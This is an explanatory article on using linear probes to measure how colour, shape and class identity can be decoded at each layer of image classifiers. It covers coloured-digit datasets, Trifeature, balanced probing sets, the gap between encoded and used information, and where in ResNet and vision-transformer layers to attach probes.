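# Probing a network layer by layer for colour and shape

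## What it means for a layer to encode colour, shape or class

A neural network that classifies images is a series of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives each class a score. The outputs in between are long lists of numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, and they look like noise to a human reader. Probing is a way to find out what information they contain. A researcher takes a trained network, records one layer's output for many images, and trains a small separate classifier to predict a property of the image, such as the object's colour, from those numbers alone. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve that shows where in the network the property is easy or hard to read. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such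 classifiers to follow a network's own classes through its layers, but the method works for any labelled property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, list "diagnostic classification" and "auxiliary prediction tasks" among its other names.

Colour and shape are natural to probe for because an image network can classify an image correctly while relying on the wrong one. A common view is that these networks encode colour in the early layers and class in the late ones, and lose colour somewhere in between. If this view were accurate, the worry that networks classify objects by colour would seem exaggerated. Whether it is accurate, and whether that would settle the worry, depends on what it means for a layer to encode a property.

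### Digits printed in colour

The example used throughout is a network that names digits printed in colour, where each digit usually has its own colour. The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits, which several research groups have coloured in slightly different ways. *Learning from Failure* (2020) picks ten colours at random and pairs each with one digit. Most training images show a digit in a shade close to its own colour, and the rest show it in a shade of one of the other nine. The share of images in the digit's own colour ranges from 95% in the mildest version to 99.5% in the most severe, so of the 60,000 training images, 3,000 in the mildest version and 300 in the most severe have another digit's colour.

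In a set of coloured digits, 3 might usually be red and 7 usually green. A network trained on these images can learn to name the digit by its shape, or it can learn that red means 3. In the mildest version, the colour rule is right on about 95% of the training images. When the colours are random, as in the test images of an earlier coloured MNIST from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), the rule is right one time in ten. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out that only a network that uses shape gets both the usual and the unusual images right.

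The target feature is the property given by the training labels, here the digit. A core feature, such as the digit's shape, predicts the class both in training and after the data change. A spurious feature, here colour, predicts the class only in training. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) calls colour in its own coloured digits a "low-level spurious feature", but a feature can be either one without the other. *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) studies networks meant to estimate depth from stripes of light projected onto an object, and there the suspect cue is the object's shape.

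A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the feature's link with the class breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when location no longer matched category, which showed that it had learned to classify by location. An ordinary test set, drawn in the same way as the training set, cannot expose such a rule. For the coloured digits, the colour rule would score 95% again on such a test set.

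### What a layer puts out

A layer of a convolutional network holds a set of small filters. Each filter slides over the layer's input and gives one number at every position, high where the local pattern fits the filter. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel, and the layer's output is a stack of these channels. The grid shrinks and the number of channels grows with depth. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels (red, green and blue). A block of layers partway through outputs 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels, and the last block outputs 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels.

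That last output comes to 100,352 numbers per image, and the earlier one to about four times as many. Researchers therefore often pool the output by averaging each channel over all its positions, which leaves one number per channel. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed the same averaging as a step inside the network, just before the final classification. An average keeps how strongly a pattern occurred but loses where it occurred. Red ink can still be identified as red after averaging, but a 6 and a 9 consist of much the same strokes in different places, so an early layer whose channels respond only to short edges will give them similar averages, even though their full grids differ. When shape seems to emerge only in later layers, the averaging may be part of the reason.

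A vision transformer is built differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector of fixed length with one learned linear map. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and in their smallest model each vector has 768 entries. They added a code for the patch's position and put one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence; its final state feeds the classifier. Every block then updates all the vectors *z* in two steps:

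*z′* = *z* + attention(norm(*z*))

*z*(next) = *z′* + MLP(norm(*z′*))

Here norm rescales the vectors, attention passes information between patches, and the MLP, a two-layer network, works on each vector separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the old vector instead of replacing it. The old information stays in the sum unless a later step cancels or outweighs it, which is some reason, though hardly proof, to expect colour to remain in later layers. The blocks of ResNet-50 also add their output to their input.

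A layer's representation of an image is the layer's activations in response to that image, written as one vector. In a transformer, this vector may be the class token or the average over patches, and the choice matters for colour. Before the first block, the class token is the same for every image, so a probe cannot recover colour from it, while the patch average already encodes the pixels' colours linearly.

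### Colour, shape and class identity

The class identity of an image is the category the network is trained to assign to it. A digit's class depends only on its shape, though one class can include several shapes, such as a 7 with or without a bar. Outline alone does not determine an object's class. A round clock has the same outline as a plate but belongs to the same class as a square clock.

Separating shape from category in a set of pictures takes deliberate design. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used 54 grey images that crossed six categories, including animals, tools and minerals, with nine types of shape. To check that the crossing had worked, they gave a simple classifier coarse statistics of edges and their orientations. It picked the right shape out of six in 69% of cases but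 the right category in only 10%, which is below chance.

For the coloured digits, then, the shape curve and the class curve are the same. In a network trained on photographs, a late rise in class identity could come from shape, texture or the usual background, and the class curve alone is not enough to determine which.

### Probes, decodability and depth profiles

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the representations of a frozen network, whose weights stay fixed. For a representation *h*, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). The matrix *W* has one row of weights per label, *b* adds a constant to each label's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A probe for ten colours on the pooled output of ResNet-50's last block has 20,490 trainable parameters, compared with about 26 million in the network.

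The decodability of a property at a layer is the accuracy of a linear probe on images the probe was not trained on. This is a narrower notion than information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw file contents. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph could warn someone about the lion in time to save their life. Similarly, a layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer before it, but the class may be much easier to read from it. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken good probe accuracy as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of what a layer holds, often without defining these words.

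Plotting decodability against layer gives the depth profile of a property. Profiles for properties with different numbers of labels need a common scale, and chance-adjusted accuracy supplies one:

(accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

for *K* equally frequent labels, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that names one of ten colours correctly 55% of the time scores 0.5, and a probe that is right 55% of the time about two shapes scores 0.1. The untrained baseline is the depth profile of the same architecture with random weights, and it shows how much of a curve owes nothing to training.

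The crossover depth is the depth at which the profile for shape or class rises above the profile for colour. Ten colours that lie close together are harder to tell apart than ten that lie far apart, so a different palette can move the crossover without any change to the network. The crossover depth alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the network switches from colour to shape or class at that point.

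### Encoded and used

A layer encodes a property if a probe can decode the property from it, and the network uses that property if changing it in the layer changes the network's output. Belinkov attributes the gap between encoding and use to how probing is set up. The researcher trains the network for its own task and then trains the probe separately, so the probe's success shows a correlation between the representation and the property, but not whether the network uses the property to make its predictions.

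Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated the gap in networks trained on text. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from the networks' representations of other sentences. For one network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The parallel with images is fairly close, since colour is already present in the pixels and a network does not have to learn to add it.

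Even when a probe can read a property very accurately, the model may be able to do less with it than one would expect. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), language models learned invented nouns. A probe recovered the shape that went with each trained noun 99.2% of the time, but the models stayed at chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns.

The absence of information is stronger evidence about use than its presence, because a network cannot use information it does not have. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) therefore describes extractability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. However, this condition covers information encoded in any form, while a linear probe finds only information encoded linearly. When a probe fails, either the property is absent or the probe is too weak to find it, a caveat repeated in the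 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Colour early, class late

The hypothesis under test is that in a trained image classifier, colour is easiest to decode in the early layers and gets harder with depth, while class identity is hard to decode at first and becomes easy in the late layers. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) provides some recent evidence for the part about colour. It measured how human-like the arrangement of colours is at each depth of eleven vision networks. In nine of them, the arrangement became less human-like towards the output. The two exceptions were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

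Curves of that form can be read in two ways. On the discarding reading, the network discards colour at some depth, so a red 3 and a green 3 end up as nearly the same vector. On the persistence reading, colour stays, and the later layers only rearrange the representation until a linear classifier can read the class from it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) pose the same choice in *What shapes feature representations?* when they ask whether irrelevant information is "suppressed, or just ignored".

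A network can classify images well without discarding colour. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed this with *i-RevNet*, a convolutional network that can run backwards from any layer before the last step to recover the image, so those layers lose no information. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, its error rate was 24.7%, the same as an ordinary ResNet's, although it needed 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7%. The network's classes still separated step by step with depth. Discarding information, which the paper describes as the widely held explanation of why deep networks work, therefore cannot fully explain their success. The result leaves open whether ordinary networks discard colour.

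Ordinary networks do seem to lose a good deal of information about their input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variation in a layer's own input a linear decoder could rebuild from its output. In seven of nine convolutional networks, among layers with filters wider than one position, the share fell from nearly all at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. It fell much less in the eighth network, and in the ninth it rose again at the end. The loss tracked how much a layer compressed its input more consistently than it tracked depth. These measurements are not specific to colour, and telling ten colours apart takes little more than three bits, which could easily survive in what remains. In the experiment by Zeman and colleagues, the trace of category peaked at the last layer of all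 four networks, while the trace of shape fell back only to about its level at the first layer. Hermann and Lampinen, who did test colour, found that training on another feature made colour harder to decode than in an untrained network, though it could still be decoded above chance.

The two readings have different consequences for shortcuts. Suppose the test digits have random colours and the network answers "3" whenever it sees red. Its answers then reveal the colour, and since every layer feeds the next, every layer must contain information about colour. If a whole layer, and not just its pooled average, held no such information, the network could not be using this shortcut. A decline in colour information rules out much less. If the network followed colour on one image in five and shape on the rest, anyone could guess the colour from its answers alone 28% of the time, a chance-adjusted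 accuracy of 0.2. A colour profile that falls from 1 to 0.2 is therefore compatible with a shortcut that decides a fifth of the cases, even though it looks as if the network is discarding colour.

The profile is even less informative if colour persists. A network that names digits by their colour will have a high colour curve up to the last layer, but so may one that uses shape and carries the colour along without it affecting the answer. To tell them apart, someone has to change the network's internal representation of colour and see whether the answer changes.

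Both arguments assume that colour and digit vary independently in the images used for probing. On images from the biased training set, a probe can predict colour with about 95% accuracy from the digit's shape alone, even in a layer that no longer contains colour information. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a similar effect with photographs, where probes predict an object's typical colour from greyscale images.

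## Images in which colour and shape vary separately

A link between colour and digit in the probing images can mislead a digit probe as well as a colour probe. Suppose a layer contains only the colour of the ink, and a researcher probes it with the mildest version of the biased digits, where 95% of the images show a digit in its own colour. The probe learns that red means 3 and green means 7, and it classifies 95% of the images correctly, which is a chance-adjusted accuracy of 0.94.

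A balanced set has the same number of images for each of the hundred combinations of ten digits and ten colours. A red image in this set is equally likely to show any digit, so the same probe scores 10%, or 0 after the adjustment for chance.

The probe's training images need this balance as much as its test images do. If a layer contains both colour and shape, a probe trained on biased images will probably rely on colour, which is enough for 95% accuracy on those images. It will then do badly on a balanced test, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer lacks shape. The network's own training images can be as biased as the experiment requires. In *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”*, Hermann and Lampinen describe training and validating their probes on images with uncorrelated features, even when the network had been trained on correlated ones.

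### Trifeature

Those images came from Trifeature, a synthetic dataset that Hermann and Lampinen built for the purpose. Each image measures 224 by 224 pixels and shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The dataset has 100 renderings of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images in all. To make a rendering, the researchers drew the shape inside a square of 128 by 128 pixels, turned it by a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, and placed it at a random position fully inside the image. They then applied a separately rotated texture and a colour. The textures are fine enough to tell apart from a patch of 10 by 10 pixels.

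Because position and angle vary, no fixed group of pixels identifies the object's shape. A small patch of the object is enough to identify its colour or texture, but identifying its shape usually requires a larger area.

Hermann and Lampinen also held some feature values out of training. A network learned to name seven values of its target feature, such as seven colours, from images that used only seven of the ten shapes and seven of the ten textures. Every validation image had a new shape, a new texture or both. For example, a network might learn colours from images without squares, triangles or circles, and then have to name the colours of those shapes. The training sets had 3,430 images and the validation sets had 3,570. These sizes are consistent with ten images per combination, which would give 7 × 7 × 7 × 10 images for training and 7 × 51 × 10 for validation, since 51 of the 100 pairs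 of shape and texture include a held-out value. Random guessing would be right one time in seven.

Holding out some values from training is a stricter test than balance alone. In a balanced set, colour does not predict shape, but a classifier could still learn red triangles and blue triangles as separate things with the same label. If it also recognises triangles in colours missing from its training data, it has learned something about triangles in general.

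The correlated version of Trifeature links two features, such as shape and colour. The researchers paired their values at random, say triangles with red and trapezoids with orange, and chose the probability that an object has the colour paired with its shape. At 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest have one of the other colours at random. At 1, all triangles are red. At 0.1, the two features are unrelated, because a random choice among ten colours gives the paired one a tenth of the time. The biased digits from *Learning from Failure* correspond to probabilities of 0.95 to 0.995, which lie between the two highest settings in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, 0.9 and 1.

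Each correlated training set had 4,900 images, and the validation images had the same correlation, so accuracy on these images does little to show which of the two features a network has learned. Shape and colour can be plotted as separate curves only because the probes used separate, uncorrelated images.

### Versions of the coloured digits

*Learning from Failure* samples each shade from a normal distribution around the colour's red, green and blue values, with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 0.05. A wider spread makes the colours harder to tell apart. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) later used this dataset in *DeNetDM* to probe small networks of three to five layers for digit and colour.

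A researcher cannot easily pick a balanced probing set out of the biased training images. The least biased training set has only about 33 images for each of the 90 unusual pairs of digit and colour, and the most biased has about three. The practical solution is to colour the grey digits again so that every pair is equally common. *Learning from Failure* tests its networks on a balanced set of this kind and on the same set without the usual pairs. An ordinary network trained on the least biased set scored 77.6% on the balanced set and 75.2% when the usual pairs were removed. A rule based only on colour would have scored 10% and 0%, so this network must have learned a good deal about shape.

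A better-known version has only two classes and two colours. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each image by this noisy label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in another and 0.9 in the test set. The training sets have 30,000 images each and the test set has 10,000, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses them.

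The label noise makes colour the better predictor in training. Predicting the noisy label from the digit alone is right at most 75% of the time, while predicting it from colour is right on 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. On the test images, the same colour rule is right only 10% of the time. The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored 17.1% there, and the same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling.

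The noise also complicates probing. If a layer encodes the digit perfectly and colour not at all, a probe for the noisy label will reach only 75% accuracy, or 0.5 after adjusting for chance, as though the layer had only half learned the shape. A probe for the label before the noise could reach 100%, so that label or the digit itself is a better target. These two targets are different properties, because the label 0 covers five digits with quite different forms. In this version, the curves for shape and class therefore no longer coincide as they do when each digit is its own class.

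Other versions differ in what links colour to label. Of the three in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), one creates the link by selecting which images enter the dataset, and another by confounding, where a hidden factor influences both colour and label. This difference matters for methods that try to train a network not to use colour, but not for a probe whose images are balanced.

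In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) gave each digit its own colour, with no exceptions, so digit and colour never varied separately in the training set. For testing, they swapped the colours among the digits, replaced them with new ones, or shifted them all by a constant amount.

Images with exchanged or reversed colours can be used to test a finished network, because a network that relies on colour will now give wrong answers. They are useless for fitting a probe, since colour still predicts the class even though the pairing of colours with classes has changed. The table shows how two classifiers that use only colour would score on each set. One keeps the rule it learned from the network's training images, and the other is a new probe fitted to that set. The scores follow from how each set is constructed, and the last row assumes that every digit changes colour.

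| Images | Colour rule kept from training | New probe that sees only colour |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure*, mildest training set | 95% | 95% |
| The same digits, balanced | 10% | 10% |
| The same digits, balanced, without the usual pairs | 0% | 11% |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, test images | 10% | 90% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, exchanged colours | 0% | 100% |

Colour is useless to both probes only in the balanced set. Leaving out the usual pairs still lets the new probe gain a small advantage from colour, because a red digit then cannot be a 3, which leaves nine possible digits instead of ten.

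### Large letters made of small ones

Hermann and Lampinen's second set of images separates shape from texture and has no colour labels. Each image shows a large letter built from many copies of a small one, such as a T made of little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small letter as the texture. The psychologist David Navon used such figures in the 1970s to show that people perceive the large letter faster than the small ones.

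The researchers combined 26 large letters with 26 small ones, rendered each combination at five positions, and rotated the large and small letters independently by up to 45 degrees. They excluded images in which both letters were the same, which left 3,250. For each task they held out three letters, so a network chose among 23 and guessing was right 4.3% of the time.

The large letter (shape) and the small letter (texture) come from the same alphabet, so neither property has more labels or more complex forms, and the two differ mainly in scale. The small letter doesn't help a probe identify the large one, so the probe's curve for the large letter reflects shape and not texture.

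However, pooling may favour the small letter because its strokes appear throughout the figure, while the large letter depends on how the copies are arranged.

### What simple images leave out

The meaning of "colour" is clear for a coloured digit, but in a photograph it can refer to the object or the background. Arjovsky and colleagues open with the example of a network that tells cows from camels by whether the landscape is green pasture or beige desert. A probe for the cow's colour would miss this shortcut, which relies on the colour of the background. Some digit datasets cover part of this problem. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses the task of classifying digits as odd or even, and colours the digit in one version and the background in another. Whether the digit or the background is coloured can affect a probe on pooled output. Ink covers a small part of the image, and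 an 8 has more ink than a 1, so the average mixes the colour of the ink with its amount.

Colours also differ in brightness. Pure green becomes a grey about twice as light as pure red in the usual conversion to greyscale, so a probe could tell the two apart in a layer that encodes only light and dark. The colours in *Learning from Failure* are random and not matched for brightness. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, avoided this problem by showing 50 objects in 12 colours with the same mean luminance and saturation, calibrated in CIELUV, a colour space based on human vision. A network may weight red, green and blue values differently from the eye, so colours that look equally bright to a person may not be equally bright to the network.

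*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* converts photographs to greyscale and then applies histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's brightness values evenly over the available range. In four sizes of one vision transformer, equalisation lowered the accuracy of a probe for typical colour by about four to five percentage points, so brightness had evidently been helping the probe.

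Texture is a third cue besides colour and shape, and coloured digits have almost none. Trifeature varies texture independently, but with ten artificial patterns unrelated to the shapes they fill. On real objects, texture and outline are usually correlated. Taylor and Xu therefore made two versions of every object, one with its natural surface detail and one as a silhouette in a single flat colour. A result that holds for the silhouettes cannot depend on texture. However, they chose their 50 objects from a set of 500 so that a late layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, would respond to them as differently as possible, which probably makes the objects easier to tell apart than most.

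The typical colours of natural classes are the hardest thing to reproduce with simple images. A 3 can be any colour, but bananas are mostly yellow, and ordinary photographs won't provide as many blue bananas as yellow ones. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* uses 708 classes of objects, each with one of ten typical colours and up to five images. Such classes were awkward to find. Wikidata, one of the sources, supplied mostly Pokémon characters, and the researchers kept 50 of them, preferring colours that were rare among the other classes. White is still the typical colour of 99 classes and grey of only 48, so a probe that always answers "white" is right 14% of the time. The baseline is therefore 14%, rather than the 10% it would be if the ten colours were equally common.

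Each class in this dataset has exactly one colour label, so the images cannot be balanced to make colour independent of class. The researchers instead trained the colour probe on four fifths of the classes and tested it on the rest, so that it could not succeed by recognising a banana and using a learned link between bananas and yellow. The probe that names the object needs training examples of every class, so for that probe they held out individual images. Holding out classes does not remove the link between colour and broader kinds of object, though. If most plants in the training classes are green, the colour probe may label an unfamiliar plant green because it looks like a plant.

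Recolouring photographs breaks the link between colour and shape, but it also produces objects such as blue strawberries, which almost never appeared in the network's training images. The network's layers may respond to these differently than to ordinary fruit.

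## Fitting a probe at every layer and reading the curves

Once the images are balanced, drawing a depth profile is mostly routine. Researchers freeze the network, pass each image through it once, and store every layer's activations with the image's colour and shape labels. They then train a probe for each layer on this stored data. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once, and a probe must not disturb the network it measures. If the network is still learning while the probes train, researchers have to stop the probes' errors from changing its weights.

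### From activations to a classifier

The stored activations are often too large to use as they are. Flattening 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels, the output of a middle block of ResNet-50, gives a vector of 401,408 numbers per image, and a probe for ten colours then has about four million parameters. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 512 numbers and 5,130 parameters. This saves storage and reduces overfitting, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when a representation has more numbers than the probe has training images. Alain and Bengio, who found layers with a few million numbers in the network Inception v3, also suggest keeping a random subset of the numbers, the same for every image. A subset preserves some of the image's layout but leaves out most of the layer's numbers.

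The researcher then standardises each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the probe's training images only. Without this step, the penalty in the loss below would be larger for layers whose channels have small values, because those channels need larger weights to have the same effect.

For a standardised representation *h*, the probe's softmax, written out for one label *k*, is

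*p*(*k* | *h*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

where *w*ₖ is the row of *W* for that label. Training looks for the weights that minimise

*L*(*W*, *b*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖*w*ₖ‖²

over *n* training images with correct labels *y*ᵢ. The sum over images, called the cross-entropy, is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The sum over labels is the L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small so that the probe relies less on accidental patterns in its training images. This loss is convex, so a probe cannot settle in a poor local minimum. If training runs long enough, two layers get different accuracies because their activations differ, and not because one fit was luckier.

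The size of the penalty, λ, matters more. A large λ keeps every probe close to guessing, a small one lets it overfit, and the best value varies with the layer. It is safest to fit each probe with several values of λ, keep the one that does best on a validation set, and then measure accuracy on a third set of images. Hermann and Lampinen tried 36 settings for each decoder, combining six learning rates with six strengths of weight decay, which plays the role of λ. They kept the setting and the point in training with the highest validation accuracy. Since they mention no third set, the accuracies they report are probably a little too high.

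The strictest test uses combinations of colour and shape that were absent from the probe's training data. *SynCo* (2026), a study of how models combine information from two inputs, splits Trifeature this way, using 800 of the 1,000 combinations for training and 200 for evaluation. With ten colours and ten shapes, a researcher could use 60 of the 100 pairs for training, 20 for choosing λ and 20 for the test, keeping every colour and every shape equally common within each set.

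A probe that relies on the wrong property does badly when tested on new pairs. Suppose a layer encodes only colour. A shape probe trained there learns that red goes with six of the shapes and never with the other four. The red test images show two of those four, so the probe gets all of them wrong, whereas always giving the same answer would be right 10% of the time. In this design, an accuracy well below 10% therefore suggests that the shape probe relies on colour.

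### A worked example

This example uses an invented network with five layers, tested on ten colours and ten shapes that are all equally common. The chance-adjusted accuracy of either probe is (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9. The last column of the table is for a variation discussed below.

| Layer | Colour accuracy | Shape accuracy | Colour, adjusted | Shape, adjusted | Finer hues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
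| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The onset of a property is the depth at which its profile first reaches a level fixed in advance, here 0.5. Colour is already above 0.5 at layer 1. Shape reaches it between layers 2 and 3, at a depth of 2.67 if the curve is straight between layers. With a level of 0.2, the onset of shape would be 1.5, so an onset means little without its level. The half-drop is the depth at which a profile has fallen to half its peak. For colour, this depth is 4.67.

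The crossover depth also needs interpolation, because two curves rarely meet exactly at a layer. If *c* and *s* are the adjusted values for colour and shape, and the curves cross between layers ℓ and ℓ + 1, then

crossover depth = ℓ + [*c*(ℓ) − *s*(ℓ)] / ([*c*(ℓ) − *s*(ℓ)] + [*s*(ℓ+1) − *c*(ℓ+1)])

Here this gives 3 + 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3.75. The network has no layer 3.75, so the result only places the point where shape overtakes colour somewhere between layers 3 and 4. How certain even that range is depends on the size of the test set. The gap of 0.1 at layer 4 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,000 test images but about 0.065 with 100, in which case the true crossing could well lie beyond layer 4.

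At layer 5 the colour probe is still right on 46% of the images, or 0.40 above chance on the adjusted scale, so it would be misleading to say that the network switches from colour to shape at depth 3.75. If layer 5 feeds the network's final linear classifier, that value also limits how far the network can rely on colour, because a linear probe could copy the classifier's weights and guess the colour from its answers. A value of 0.40 is compatible with a shortcut that decides up to two answers in five, just as 0.2 was compatible with one that decides a fifth of them.

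Suppose each colour came in four shades, and the researcher relabels the same images with forty finer hues. The hue probe's adjusted values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The last of these corresponds to an accuracy of about 12%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The crossover moves to 2 + 0.5 / 0.6, or about 2.83, and the half-drop moves from 4.67 to 3.25, even though the network, its activations and the shape curve haven't changed. A network can tell red from green without telling crimson from scarlet, so the final value of 0.1 doesn't mean that colour can decide only one answer in ten. A probe can put an upper bound on the size of a shortcut only if its labels match the distinctions the shortcut would use.

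Adjusting for chance does not make properties equally hard to decode. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, which has far more object classes than colours, uses rank correlation across layers to compare how the colour and object curves rise and fall, rather than comparing their heights. This avoids the problem of scale but cannot give the depth at which the curves cross. The researchers also scored the two properties differently. For colour, they averaged the probe's probabilities over all images of a class and made one prediction per class. For objects, they scored each held-out image separately.

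### Where in the layer to measure

A probe can be attached at several places in a layer, and the choice can matter as much as the labels. Averaging over positions can hide shape in early layers, as with the 6 and the 9. It may lose less information in late layers, because each position already draws on most of the image. Hermann and Lampinen probed an untrained ResNet-50 just before and just after its final averaging step, using large letters made of small ones. Accuracy for both the large and the small letters was about 25% before averaging and slightly lower after it, compared with 4.3% for guessing. However, the layer has about 100,000 numbers per image before averaging, and the whole dataset has only 3,250 images. Overfitting may therefore have lowered the accuracy before averaging, making the drop look smaller than it would otherwise have been.

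In a vision transformer, the researcher has to choose which tokens to probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a transformer that counts objects, using probes to read the count from the class token, the object patches and the background patches. All three probes did poorly in the early layers. By the middle layers, the probe on the class token was about 90% accurate, while the object patches held only weak traces of the count. In the final layers, the count was easy to read even from the background patches. Replacing the class token with one from another image changed the network's answer only when the swap was made in the final layers, so for several layers a probe could read the count from a token that did not yet determine the answer.

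Colour, unlike a count, is in the patches from the start. A colour probe's accuracy may therefore start high and fall over the layers when it is fitted to the patch average, but start at chance and rise when it is fitted to the class token in the same network. The claim that colour is easiest to read in early layers may hold only for the patches.

Some researchers give the probe both the class token and the patch average. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) concatenates them in that order, which doubles the length of the probe's input. SigLIP 2 has no class token, so the paper uses a learned weighted average of the patches instead. The probe can use whichever half of the input is better, but its accuracy alone does not show which half that was.

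A probe can also read each patch's token separately instead of averaging the tokens. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tests how well a linear decoder can recover a patch's colour, edge orientation and texture from that patch's own token. Each image gives 196 tokens, and each split of the data has 1.96 million. If colour decodability falls in this test, the token describes its own patch less well, but the colour may still be readable from other tokens.

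### Choosing the layer and the module together

Each block of a transformer also computes several intermediate results before its output. Most studies probe only the output, which is part of the residual stream, the running sum that each block adds to. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 probes at eight places per block. Nearly 90,000 were on 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and the rest were on nine language models. For the vision models, the researchers averaged over patches, left out the class token, standardised the features and used the same L2 penalty everywhere.

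The main vision experiments paired each of 15 models with each of 18 image datasets, giving 270 cases. The table shows how often each place gave the most accurate probe. *z* is the block's input, and *z′* is the sum after attention.

| Place in the block | Share of the 270 cases in which it was best |
|---|---|
| norm(*z*), the input to attention | 6.3% |
| Output of attention | 7.4% |
| *z′* | 3.7% |
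| norm(*z′*), the input to the MLP | 9.3% |
| Inside the MLP, after the first linear map | 0.4% |
| Inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function | 64.8% |
| Output of the MLP | 2.2% |
| Output of the block | 5.9% |

Odonnat and colleagues measured accuracy gains over the usual choice of probing the last block's output. Searching every layer and every module improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. For the models with 307 million parameters, the average improvement ranged from 1.7 to 4.4 points, depending on the model family. Searching over layers but probing only block outputs achieved 31.9% of the full search's gain. Probing the last block after the nonlinear function achieved 41.9% without any search, and choosing the best layer for that module achieved 78.1%. How well a module works also depends on its depth. In the smallest supervised vision transformer, probing the last block's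 nonlinear activations lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, though the same module did well in earlier blocks.

The full search chooses the probe location with the highest test accuracy, so the researchers treat its gain as an upper bound. A model with 24 blocks has 192 locations to probe, and the best of 192 noisy measurements will be partly due to luck.

In most of these models, the nonlinear activations form a vector about four times as long as the block's output. To check whether length explains the activations' advantage, Odonnat and colleagues also probed the output of the MLP's first linear map, which is just as long. Those probes did worse than probes on the block's output, so they conclude that length alone is not the reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a linear probe can't read anything from a linear map's output that it couldn't read from the map's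 input, however long the output is. A better control would be a random linear map followed by the same nonlinear function.

The order of averaging and nonlinearity may matter for colour. Averaging a linear function of the patches gives the same result as applying the function to their average, so an image that is half red and half green gives the same result as one filled evenly with the mixture of the two. If the nonlinear function comes before the averaging, the results can differ. A colour probe might therefore do better inside the MLP than at the block's output, even though both draw on the same patches. Odonnat and colleagues probed only for each dataset's own classes, so whether this happens for colour is an open question.

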